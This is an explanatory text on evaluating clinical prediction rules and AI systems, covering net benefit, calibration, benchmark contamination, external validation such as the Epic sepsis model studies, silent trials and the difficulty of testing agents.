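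For an agentic system, the decision may be whether to act or to escalate to a person. Suppose an agent approves routine medication orders and can refer any order to a pharmacist. If catching one dangerous order is worth 199 needless referrals, the agent should refer every order with at least a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. Checking that it does so takes a lot of data. Even to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of approved orders are dangerous, the developer would need to review about 600 of them and find no dangerous ones.

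### Net benefit

Once there is a threshold, net benefit measures whether using the rule does more good than harm. For *n* people, with TP true positives, FP false positives and a threshold of *pt*, the formula is:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *pt*/(1 − *pt*)

The last term converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false positives offset one true positive. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares it to the exchange rate a wine importer uses to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

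Suppose a rule has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 70% and a threshold of 10%. The table gives the results for 1,000 people in two places, one where 10% have the condition and one where 2% do.

| Prevalence | Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Use the rule | 80 | 270 | 0.050 |
| 10% | Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 10% | Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
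| 2% | Use the rule | 16 | 294 | −0.017 |
| 2% | Treat everyone | 20 | 980 | −0.089 |
| 2% | Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first setting, using the rule is as good as finding five cases per 100 people with no false alarms. In the second, it is worse than treating no one, even though its sensitivity, specificity and AUC (0.75) are the same. Only 16 of the 310 people it flags there have the condition, or about 5%, which is below the 10% risk at which treatment was judged worthwhile. With this sensitivity, specificity and treatment threshold, using the rule is better than treating everyone or treating no one only where between 4% and 28% of people have the condition.

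Poor calibration can do the same damage. If a model's predictions were all ten times too low, a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that the risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

A rule has to at least have a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. An AI developer should also name the practice that the system would replace, such as a nurse's judgement or an existing checklist, and calculate that practice's net benefit on the same cases. Vickers and colleagues note that the basic formula leaves out the effort of running the model, so a tiny advantage may not justify using it. The calculation also assumes that people act on every result, which only an impact study can check.

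### Freezing the result

The last step of derivation is to fix the rule and publish it in full, including the constant and every weight. Researchers often round the weights to whole points to make a rule easier to use. Rounding makes the rule somewhat less accurate, so if doctors will use the rounded version, researchers need to test that version.

An AI system has more parts to fix, including the exact model version, the prompt, the documents it can search, its tools and permissions, and settings such as how long it reasons before answering. Zhou points out that a new model version or an edited prompt can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's code. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the results in *Humanity's First Exam* because requests for that model had started going to its successor before testing began.

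### Why a benchmark score is derivation evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers often cite benchmark scores as proof that an AI system is ready for use, but they also use such scores to choose the model, prompt and settings. A score that guided those choices is likely to be too high, for the same reasons that a rule's accuracy on its derivation data is likely to be too high.

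One reason is contamination, in which a model's training data include the benchmark's questions or answers. This fits Moons and colleagues' definition of data leakage, in which development data enter the evaluation. Kelly and colleagues at Google guarded against it by writing new questions and publishing only 112 of their 544. If a later model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation. A private set provides better evidence than a public one, but it is still closer to a held-back part of the derivation data than to external validation, because its questions do not come from the place where the system will work.

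Choosing the best of several configurations also inflates its score. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on a 200-question benchmark, and each has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would typically score about 94% by luck. Similar prompts make overlapping errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but only a test on fresh questions can measure it. Configurations can also differ in real performance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got every answer right on 92.4% of question families (groups of closely related questions) at its highest reasoning setting and 74.3% at a low one. A hospital that runs the low setting to save money can't rely on the higher score.

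Finally, a headline score usually counts single tries, while a working system has to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. They wrote four versions of each task, with small changes in wording or layout, and ran every question six times to estimate the chance of consistent success.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries across a family |
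|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points below it on whole families. Part of the gap came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. Without the refusals, Claude's family score would have been 67.4%. Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the intended use, since it may be harmless in a system that passes refused cases to a person.

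The pattern of a model's errors affects which safeguards will work. GPT-6.2 Astra gave at least one right answer in four tries on 97.9% of questions, barely above its single-try rate, so asking it again would correct almost none of its mistakes. Different models also tended to fail on the same version of a task, so a second model is a weaker check than its own accuracy suggests. Escalating only when a model sounds unsure is also unsafe. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, but OpenAI's models did so in only 7%, and nobody counted how often either company's models hedged when they were right.

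These failure rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and they tested models without tools or a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, below the 96% to 98% that the five best models scored on the full set. The 90.8% probably overstates human accuracy, because the team had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved. But nobody tested whether people are consistent across repeated tries and reworded versions, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would be less reliable than the person it replaced.

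## Testing the system in new places and on new people

External validation follows derivation, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) divides it into five steps. Researchers obtain a suitable dataset, calculate the rule's prediction for each person in it, compare the predictions with what happened, work out whether decisions based on them would do more good than harm, and report everything. They apply the rule as its developers specified it, without re-estimating the weights.

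The dataset used to test a rule has to match the rule's intended use, both in when the predictors are measured and in which people are included. UK Biobank, a large British research database, covers only people aged 40 to 69, so a good result there would not show how accurate a rule is for younger or older patients.

### New periods, new sites and new settings

The easiest external test of a clinical prediction rule uses later patients from the hospital whose data were used to develop it. Testing the rule on patients from another hospital is harder, and moving it to a different kind of setting, such as from a specialist centre to a family doctor's surgery, is harder still. Riley and colleagues call success among similar patients reproducibility and success among different ones transportability. A developer who has shown only reproducibility has little basis for selling an AI system to a new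 kind of customer.

Testing a model on a randomly held-back part of its original data is not external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI model for finding hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUC of 0.78 on randomly held-back patients. When researchers matched fracture and non-fracture images on patient characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, about the same as chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from these patient and hospital differences. The random split had concealed this because both parts of the data came from the same scanners and reflected the same ordering habits.

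Case mix varies even between hospitals that admit patients under the same criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Measurements also vary. In another ovarian study, individual clinicians recorded hormonal therapy use in anywhere from roughly 0% to 20% of their patients, because some asked more thoroughly than others and they disagreed about what counted.

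A change in case mix can lower the AUC even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose a rule relies mostly on age. It will easily rank people aged 20 to 90 by risk, but it will have difficulty ranking people aged 60 to 65 because their risks are similar. A lower AUC at a new site therefore doesn't prove that the rule is faulty.

Who runs the test may also affect the result. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (2014) reviews 78 articles that tested rules on new data. The average AUC was 0.78 when a rule's developers took part in the test and 0.72 when independent researchers ran it. The two groups tested different rules on different patients, so some of the gap could reflect harder tests instead of favourable reporting. But developers can choose which dataset to use and which results to publish, and a buyer cannot see the datasets and results they left out.

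### Good ranking with the wrong risks

Of those 78 articles, 53 (68%) did not report calibration, even though a rule can rank patients well and still get their risks wrong. For example, a rule that sorts 800 patients into four equal groups and predicts exactly double the true risk in each would still rank the groups correctly.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Observed risk | Patients with the condition |
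|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 5% | 10 |
| 200 | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| 200 | 40% | 20% | 40 |
| 200 | 80% | 40% | 80 |

Halving every prediction would leave the AUC at 0.74 but change the decisions. At a decision threshold of 15%, doctors should treat the people in the bottom two rows of the table. With the doubled predictions, they also treat those in the second row, where 180 of 200 people do not have the condition. Net benefit falls from 0.088 to 0.074. That is still better than treating everyone (0.044), which illustrates Riley and colleagues' point that a poorly calibrated rule can remain useful. Whether it does depends on the threshold and the size of the error.

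Prediction models often misestimate risk in practice. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so anyone who watched only the AUC would have missed that the model was overstating risk by a factor of 2.7 by the end.

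### The Tufts registry of heart and circulation models

A group at Tufts Medical Center in Boston keeps a registry of prediction models for heart and circulatory disease. In *External validations of cardiovascular clinical prediction models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) searched for all published tests of the 1,382 models in the registry and found 2,030. More than half of the models had no published test, while one version of EuroSCORE had 94.

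The median AUC was 0.77 in derivation and 0.73 in validation. Measured as a share of the AUC above 0.5, the median loss was 11%. Performance fell in 795 of the 1,147 validations that allowed a comparison, or 69%. (The paper's abstract gives 81%, but that cannot be right if, as the same abstract reports, at least a quarter of validations showed a gain.)

Two clinicians also judged how closely each set of test patients resembled the patients used to develop the model, based on the setting, entry criteria, treatments, era and length of follow-up. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related groups, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. Performance in a new place was unpredictable even for a model with many validations. The EuroSCORE version that was tested 94 times had AUCs ranging from 0.48 to 0.90.

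Published articles rarely contain enough detail to calculate net benefit, so the Tufts group ran its own tests. In *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models* (2022), Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues applied 104 models to patient-level data from completed clinical trials, for 158 validations in all. The median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, about halfway to 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

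The loss was much larger than in the published tests, partly because people who enter a trial resemble one another more than ordinary patients do. To separate this effect of case mix from faults in the models, Gulati and colleagues calculated the AUC each model would have had if its predictions had been exactly right for the trial's patients, and found a median of 0.68. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the fall to case mix. Van Calster and colleagues put it at one third, but they seem to have reversed the two parts, since the drop from 0.76 to 0.68 is the part due to case mix. On either estimate, a substantial part of the loss came from the models themselves.

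The results for decisions were worse. Gulati and colleagues called a model harmful if its net benefit was below that of the better of two simple policies, treating everyone or treating no one. They could check this in 132 of the validations, using thresholds from half to twice the outcome rate among the trial's patients.

| Decision threshold | Validations in which using the model was harmful |
|---|---|
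| Half the outcome rate | 72 (55%) |
| Equal to the outcome rate | 10 (8%) |
| Twice the outcome rate | 58 (44%) |
| Any point in the range | 120 (91%) |

The figure of 91% overstates the danger, because a doctor uses a model at one threshold rather than across the whole range, and Gulati and colleagues did not base the range on the actual harms of treatment. The trials were also old. Comparing thresholds is more useful. When the threshold equals the average risk, treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of zero, so even a mediocre model can beat them. If the threshold is well below the average risk, treating everyone is already a good policy, and a model that wrongly clears a few people can easily do worse. An AI system meant to decide who can safely skip a test or review is often in that position, so it needs better calibration than one that helps with evenly balanced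 decisions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at their own health system, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

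Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated them from the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients.

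Jercich reports Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold objection is weak, because the AUC does not depend on a threshold and the model would have missed more than 67% of cases at a higher one. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, because they had sepsis, the model flagged them, and they had not received timely antibiotics. But the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 38 for each of these patients, and nobody knows whether an alert would have led to earlier treatment.

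A later study of 77,000 adults helps reconcile the figures. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports three AUCs for the same model in the same group of patients. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before the first blood culture was ordered.

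The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which was built with a different method and could be adjusted to each hospital's past data. Some of the Michigan researchers helped test it at four American health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients, using 227,091 encounters. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new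 version, which was about right this time. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
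| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital could not safely copy another's alert threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The results also leave out some of the patients who most need help. The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Since the model was already live, its alerts may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis, which would make it look more accurate than it was. This effect was probably small, because rates of sepsis did not change after the model was introduced.

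The new version's measured performance still depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospital system, without local adjustment and with the scores hidden from staff. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

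The per-patient method gives generous results because patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, which gave the model few chances to raise a false alarm, while those with sepsis stayed for about a week. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window, and Wong and colleagues got a higher AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over 12 hours at sites that had adjusted the model. Still, the hourly figures better reflect a working day for staff who receive the alerts.

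Independent testing probably contributed to a better product, but it came after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### How many cases a validation needs

A common rule of thumb is to validate a prediction model on at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, used simulations to show that this is often too few. In one scenario where half the patients had the outcome, 100 events gave a 95% confidence interval for the AUC that was 0.14 wide, for example from 0.68 to 0.82. Narrowing it to 0.05 took about 700 events among 1,400 people. Estimating calibration precisely usually takes more data than estimating the AUC.

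They propose calculating the number for each model, and illustrate this with a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which about 22% of the patients in its derivation study had:

1. Estimate how the model's predictions will be spread among the new patients, for example from the derivation study.
2. Decide how narrow the confidence interval must be for each measure, including calibration and net benefit.
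3. Pick a trial sample size and simulate that many patients, giving each a prediction and an outcome.
4. Calculate the measures and their intervals, and repeat about 500 times to find the average width.
5. Increase or reduce the sample until it is just large enough for every target.

Validating the clot model required 2,430 people, 531 of them with a clot. A clinic that saw 200 such patients a year would need 12 years to collect that many. One year of data would include about 44 people with clots, enough to detect predictions that were double the true risk but not predictions that were 20% too high. Smaller sites therefore need to pool their data or accept that they can detect only large errors.

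### Why no validation is final

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a model once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. Their best example is a model for predicting death from COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. From the spread of results, they estimated that the number of deaths in a new location could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted. The 24 validations did not establish that the model would be safe in another location, but they did show how uncertain its performance there would be, which a single favourable study would have hidden.

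Hospitals should therefore test a model locally before using it and keep checking it afterwards. Earlier validations still count, because, as Riley and colleagues point out, each good result in a different population makes success in an untested one more likely. A hospital can demand less local evidence for a model that has worked almost everywhere it has been tested than for one with a single good result. When a model is described as "validated", the hospital should ask where, when and on whom it was tested.

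### What counts as external for a general-purpose AI system

Researchers testing a clinical prediction rule can find out which patients its developers used and exclude them. Companies that make general-purpose AI models seldom publish their training data, so an outside tester usually cannot prove that a published case report or exam question was not in it. The tester therefore needs cases that could not have been in the data, or almost certainly were not.

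Testing on cases created after training ended gives the best protection against a model having already seen the answers. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a sepsis predictor built on 1,746 emergency visits from late 2023 and then tested on 754 visits from May and June 2024. Sepsis occurred in 139 of the later visits, which meets the old rule of thumb for sample size but is probably too few to measure calibration well. The cases have to be newer than the model's latest update, and a system that can search the web must not be able to look up the answers. Newness alone is not enough, because a recently written exam question is no closer to real clinical practice than an old one.

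A hospital could test the system on several hundred consecutive recent referrals, exactly as staff wrote them, and have experts judge each one without seeing the system's output. Using consecutive cases preserves the case mix, which changes when people pick examples by hand because they tend to choose clear or interesting ones. Because the records are private, they are also unlikely to be in the training data, unless the vendor trains on its customers' data. Such a test is the closest equivalent to a proper external validation, although the result applies only to that hospital and others like it.

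A new group of users is a new setting, even if the medical problems are the same. A language model depends on the user's description of a case much as a clinical rule depends on measurements, and people vary in what they notice and mention. A nurse may report chest pain spreading to the left arm, while a patient with the same condition writes that they feel strange and their arm aches. Good results with nurses are therefore weak evidence that the system is safe for patients. The test should use descriptions from real patients, because a developer writing on their behalf is likely to include the details that matter.

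Rewording cases and rerunning them are weak substitutes for external validation, because the underlying cases stay the same. These tests can reveal serious faults. Kelly and colleagues, for example, found that some models answered a question correctly but failed on a slightly changed version. Passing such a test proves much less, because a model may recognise a memorised case in new words or give the same wrong answer every time.

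Repeated runs can also make a small study look large. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the tester runs every case ten times and counts 1,000 results, the standard error appears to be about 1 point. But if the system gives the same answer each time, the extra runs add no information about how it would do on other cases, and the standard error is still 3 points.

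Independent testers are valuable because they have less reason to choose cases that favor the system or to hide a bad result. But they cannot make up for poor test material, such as a public benchmark whose questions may have been in the model's training data.

A developer should write down what would count as a pass before it sees any of these results. Van Calster and colleagues criticise common pass marks, such as an AUC above 0.7, for having no scientific basis. A better condition for wider use would be a higher net benefit than current practice at each of several sites, with enough cases to rule out a harmful difference. For an agentic system, the sites should also differ in software, record-keeping and local rules. An agent that handles medication orders correctly in one hospital may take the wrong action in another where the same field in the record means something else.

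## Running the system silently on live cases

External validation usually relies on stored records, which staff have had time to complete and correct. A silent trial runs the finished system on live cases, in the place where people would use it, and hides its outputs from everyone who could act on them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, give "shadow trial" as another name for it. Patients receive their usual care, so a bad prediction cannot hurt them. Hiding the outputs also stops them from changing the outcomes they are meant to predict. If a nurse saw a correct warning and prevented the emergency, the warning would be counted as a false alarm.

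### The procedure

1. Freeze the system and its decision threshold. After any change, start the count again.
2. Connect it to the live data feed. The software must find eligible cases as they arrive and produce each output when a user would need it.
3. Store the outputs where the staff treating the patient cannot see them.
4. Obtain the true answer from a source that does not depend on the output, such as a laboratory test or an expert who has not seen it.
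5. Log every eligible case, including those with missing inputs, crashes or late outputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) adds a count of patients whom the model does not support.
6. Compare the results with a stage gate, a set of conditions written before the first case.

Logging missing and late outputs can change the measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients have the condition, and the system produces a timely output for 90 of them and flags 81 of those 90. Its sensitivity is 90% among the patients it scored in time but 81% among all 100, which is the sensitivity the hospital would get. If the gate required a sensitivity of at least 85%, with missing outputs counted as misses, the system would fail.

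### Faults that stored records conceal

A team in Toronto built a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a held-back part of the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50 and it flagged all 523 kidneys (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*).

The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. That raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUC was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After using the first trial to fix these problems, the team retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent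 trial on 202 new patients, in which the AUC was above 0.9.

Late data entry is harder to notice. A nurse may measure a patient's temperature at ten and enter it at two, giving ten as the time of measurement. The stored record then makes it look as if a system running at eleven would have had the reading. Developers can correct for this only if the database also kept the time of entry.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much such differences matter. Their model predicts which hospital patients will develop an infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. They had built it on a research database that received records between a day and a week late, so they needed a faster feed for live use. Over twelve months and 26,864 hospital stays, the hidden predictions had an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.778 on stored data from the year before.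 The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189.

To find the cause, they later extracted the same twelve months from the research database and ran the model again. Any difference between the two runs had to come from data handling, because both covered the same period and care. Data handling explained most of the loss, even though the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The fall in AUC could have been due to chance, so the study also suggests that a carefully built feed can preserve most of a model's ability to rank patients.

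Silent running can also expose a badly chosen study group. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) silently ran 12 models at Stanford. The models predicted laboratory results when a clinician clicked a button in the record system. Corbin and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes exclude patients based on facts not yet known at the time of prediction. A study might leave out everyone who went home within a day, but live software has to score those patients too. Accuracy at Stanford differed from the earlier estimates, and Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent results where possible.

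### What published silent trials measured

Tikhomirov and colleagues published the first broad review of the method, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, in *Nature Health* in February 2026. They screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as the AUC and predictive values. Far fewer checked the outputs against a true answer established on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The articles also contained relatively little about the people who would use the system. Rokach counted 24 times as many registered silent trials as the review included articles. Some of those trials are still running and the definitions differ, but many results have probably never been published.

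The shortage of on-site checks is the more serious weakness. A silent trial that checks its predictions against billing codes repeats, on newer patients, the mistake behind Epic's first accuracy figures for its sepsis model. Routine records are sometimes enough. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that a London children's hospital ran silently on 1,052 admissions to predict how long heart patients would stay. The discharge dates showed whether the predictions were right. The Toronto kidney trial is less clear-cut because it counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons decided to operate. The surgeons had not seen the predictions, so their decisions were independent of the model, but a model could score well by reproducing their habits, including any tendency to operate unnecessarily.

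No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden, who worked on the review, says she would like the trials to become mandatory. Requiring them without setting a standard for how to determine the correct answer in each case would mostly lead to more trials that report AUCs.

### A lung cancer model and the STEP software

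The EAGLE model predicts from an ordinary microscope slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which determines the first drug a patient should receive. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York normally runs a rapid genetic test, which uses up tissue, and then full sequencing, which takes two to three weeks. The plan was to skip the rapid test whenever EAGLE's score was very low or very high.

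In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used earlier slides to choose three pairs of cutoffs for their model, EAGLE. On those slides, its AUC was 0.90 for primary tumours but only 0.76 for tumours that had spread, so they limited the intended use to primary tumours. They then ran the model silently from May to August 2024. On 197 samples the AUC was 0.89, and the median result arrived 44 minutes after the laboratory registered the sample, compared with about 49 hours for the rapid test.

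| | Rapid test alone (2022–2024) | With EAGLE, strictest cutoffs | With EAGLE, loosest cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative predictive value | 95.4% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 98.8% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Rapid tests avoided, expected from earlier slides | – | 25% | 43% |
| Rapid tests avoided, silent trial | – | 18% | 43% |

Patients were having sequencing anyway, and it provided the correct answers, so this check is better than most. But the sample was small. With the loosest cutoffs, the 95% confidence interval for the negative predictive value runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so the new procedure could still miss more mutations than the rapid test does. Sequencing also could not check EAGLE on samples with too little tissue, which matters because EAGLE tended to be less accurate on small samples and is partly meant to save tissue. The reduction in testing is also hypothetical,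 because no pathologist skipped a test.

A silent trial needs a lot of software, which hospitals often write from scratch. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a reusable version, the Silent Trial Engine for Pathology, released in August 2026. STEP searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases at set intervals and sends each new slide to the model. It gives every combination of slide and model version its own code, so overlapping searches do not process a slide twice. If the model crashes, STEP can record a failed result instead of leaving a gap. It can later attach outside information, such as a sequencing result, to each run.

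STEP has run EAGLE silently at three institutions, two in New York and one in Munich. The *STEP* paper includes no accuracy figures for these runs and no counts of missed cases, failures or delays, so it shows only that the same software can work in three different hospital systems. The 2024 figures come from the earlier EAGLE study. STEP's log also omits any case that its search doesn't find, so investigators need a separate list of eligible cases from the laboratory to know how many the software missed.

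### Benefits that a silent trial can rule out

A silent trial can set an upper limit on how many patients could be treated earlier because of the system. Suppose the system flags 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, but staff had already started treating 65 of them. At most 15 patients could have been treated earlier because of the system. If earlier treatment is the only reason to buy it, a hospital may decide to stop based on that evidence. A silent trial cannot show whether patients do better or how people respond to the system's advice, which needs trials with real users.

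Investigators can also learn about users without showing them live outputs. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families about AI in their care, discussed the tool with clinicians, and found that an untrained user could get a prediction in under a minute.

### When the hidden system finds a danger that staff missed

Running a system silently creates an ethical problem if its output would have corrected a mistake by staff. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation of chest X-ray software in which radiologists did not see the outputs and reviewers checked them afterwards using anonymised data. This protected privacy and kept the software from influencing care. But if the software had marked a tumour that a radiologist overlooked, the reviewers would have learned of it late and might have struggled to trace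 the patient.

Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, discuss the duty to watch for adverse events and intervene when a study passively collects data about its participants. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, asked 14 experts about a trial of software that screens children with diabetes for eye disease. One expert called it debatable whether researchers may "just sit back and watch" how many children with a positive result see a specialist, or must make appointments for those who do not. The case for disclosing a result is stronger in a silent trial, because only the investigators have it, whereas in the eye disease trial it was also available to the clinic.

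The argument against passing on every warning is that nobody yet knows whether the warnings are any good. Most flags from Epic's first sepsis predictor were false alarms, and investigators who relayed every flag from a model like it would be deploying an unproven system and ending the silent trial.

A reasonable compromise is to send the most alarming outputs promptly to a clinician outside the treating team, who examines the original evidence. If that clinician sees a tumour on the X-ray, they tell the patient's doctor, who then receives a human finding instead of an untested prediction. Researchers should mark these patients in the analysis, because their later care is no longer independent of the system. This works less well for forecasts, because a patient who may develop sepsis in eight hours may have nothing yet for a reviewer to confirm. For forecasts, the protocol might instead schedule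 early reviews of the results and set criteria for ending the trial.

*The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) argues that ethical guidance becomes enforceable only when protocols define thresholds and actions in advance. This is especially important in silent trials, because an investigator who improvises after seeing an alarming output will treat similar patients differently. A rule for passing on warnings also affects consent. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients when a trial using their data may affect clinical decisions, which would cover a trial with such a rule but not a fully silent one. In the United States, silent studies typically qualify for expedited ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, though the board must also decide whether the system is a medical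 device.

### Why agents are harder to test silently

When an agent runs silently, investigators can compare only its first proposed action with what the doctor did, because every later proposal depends on the doctor's treatment. Suppose an agent manages patients with low potassium. At nine o'clock it proposes a tablet and a repeat blood test at noon. The doctor, who cannot see this, starts a drip and repeats the test at eleven. Investigators can compare the two decisions made at nine. But the agent's next proposal will be based on the eleven o'clock result, which reflects the drip rather than the tablet.

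Investigators can restart the agent from the real record at each step, which yields many first actions but can hide how errors build up. If an agent is right 98% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it will complete only 67% of 20-step tasks without a mistake, but the restarted log would show 98% accuracy. The log also wouldn't show whether the agent notices and corrects its mistakes or makes them worse. In a silent trial, the agent can read a record, but if it asks the patient a question, it will get no answer.

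Three methods fill part of the gap.

| Method | What it can test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Log proposed actions without executing them | First actions on current cases, live data access, safety rules | Steps that follow the agent's own actions, and their effects |
| Run the agent in a simulated environment | Whole sequences, recovery from mistakes, rare emergencies | Whether real patients, staff and software respond as the simulation does |
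| Replay past cases | Many cases quickly, with the same cases for each new version | Results of actions that staff did not take, and faults in the live feed |

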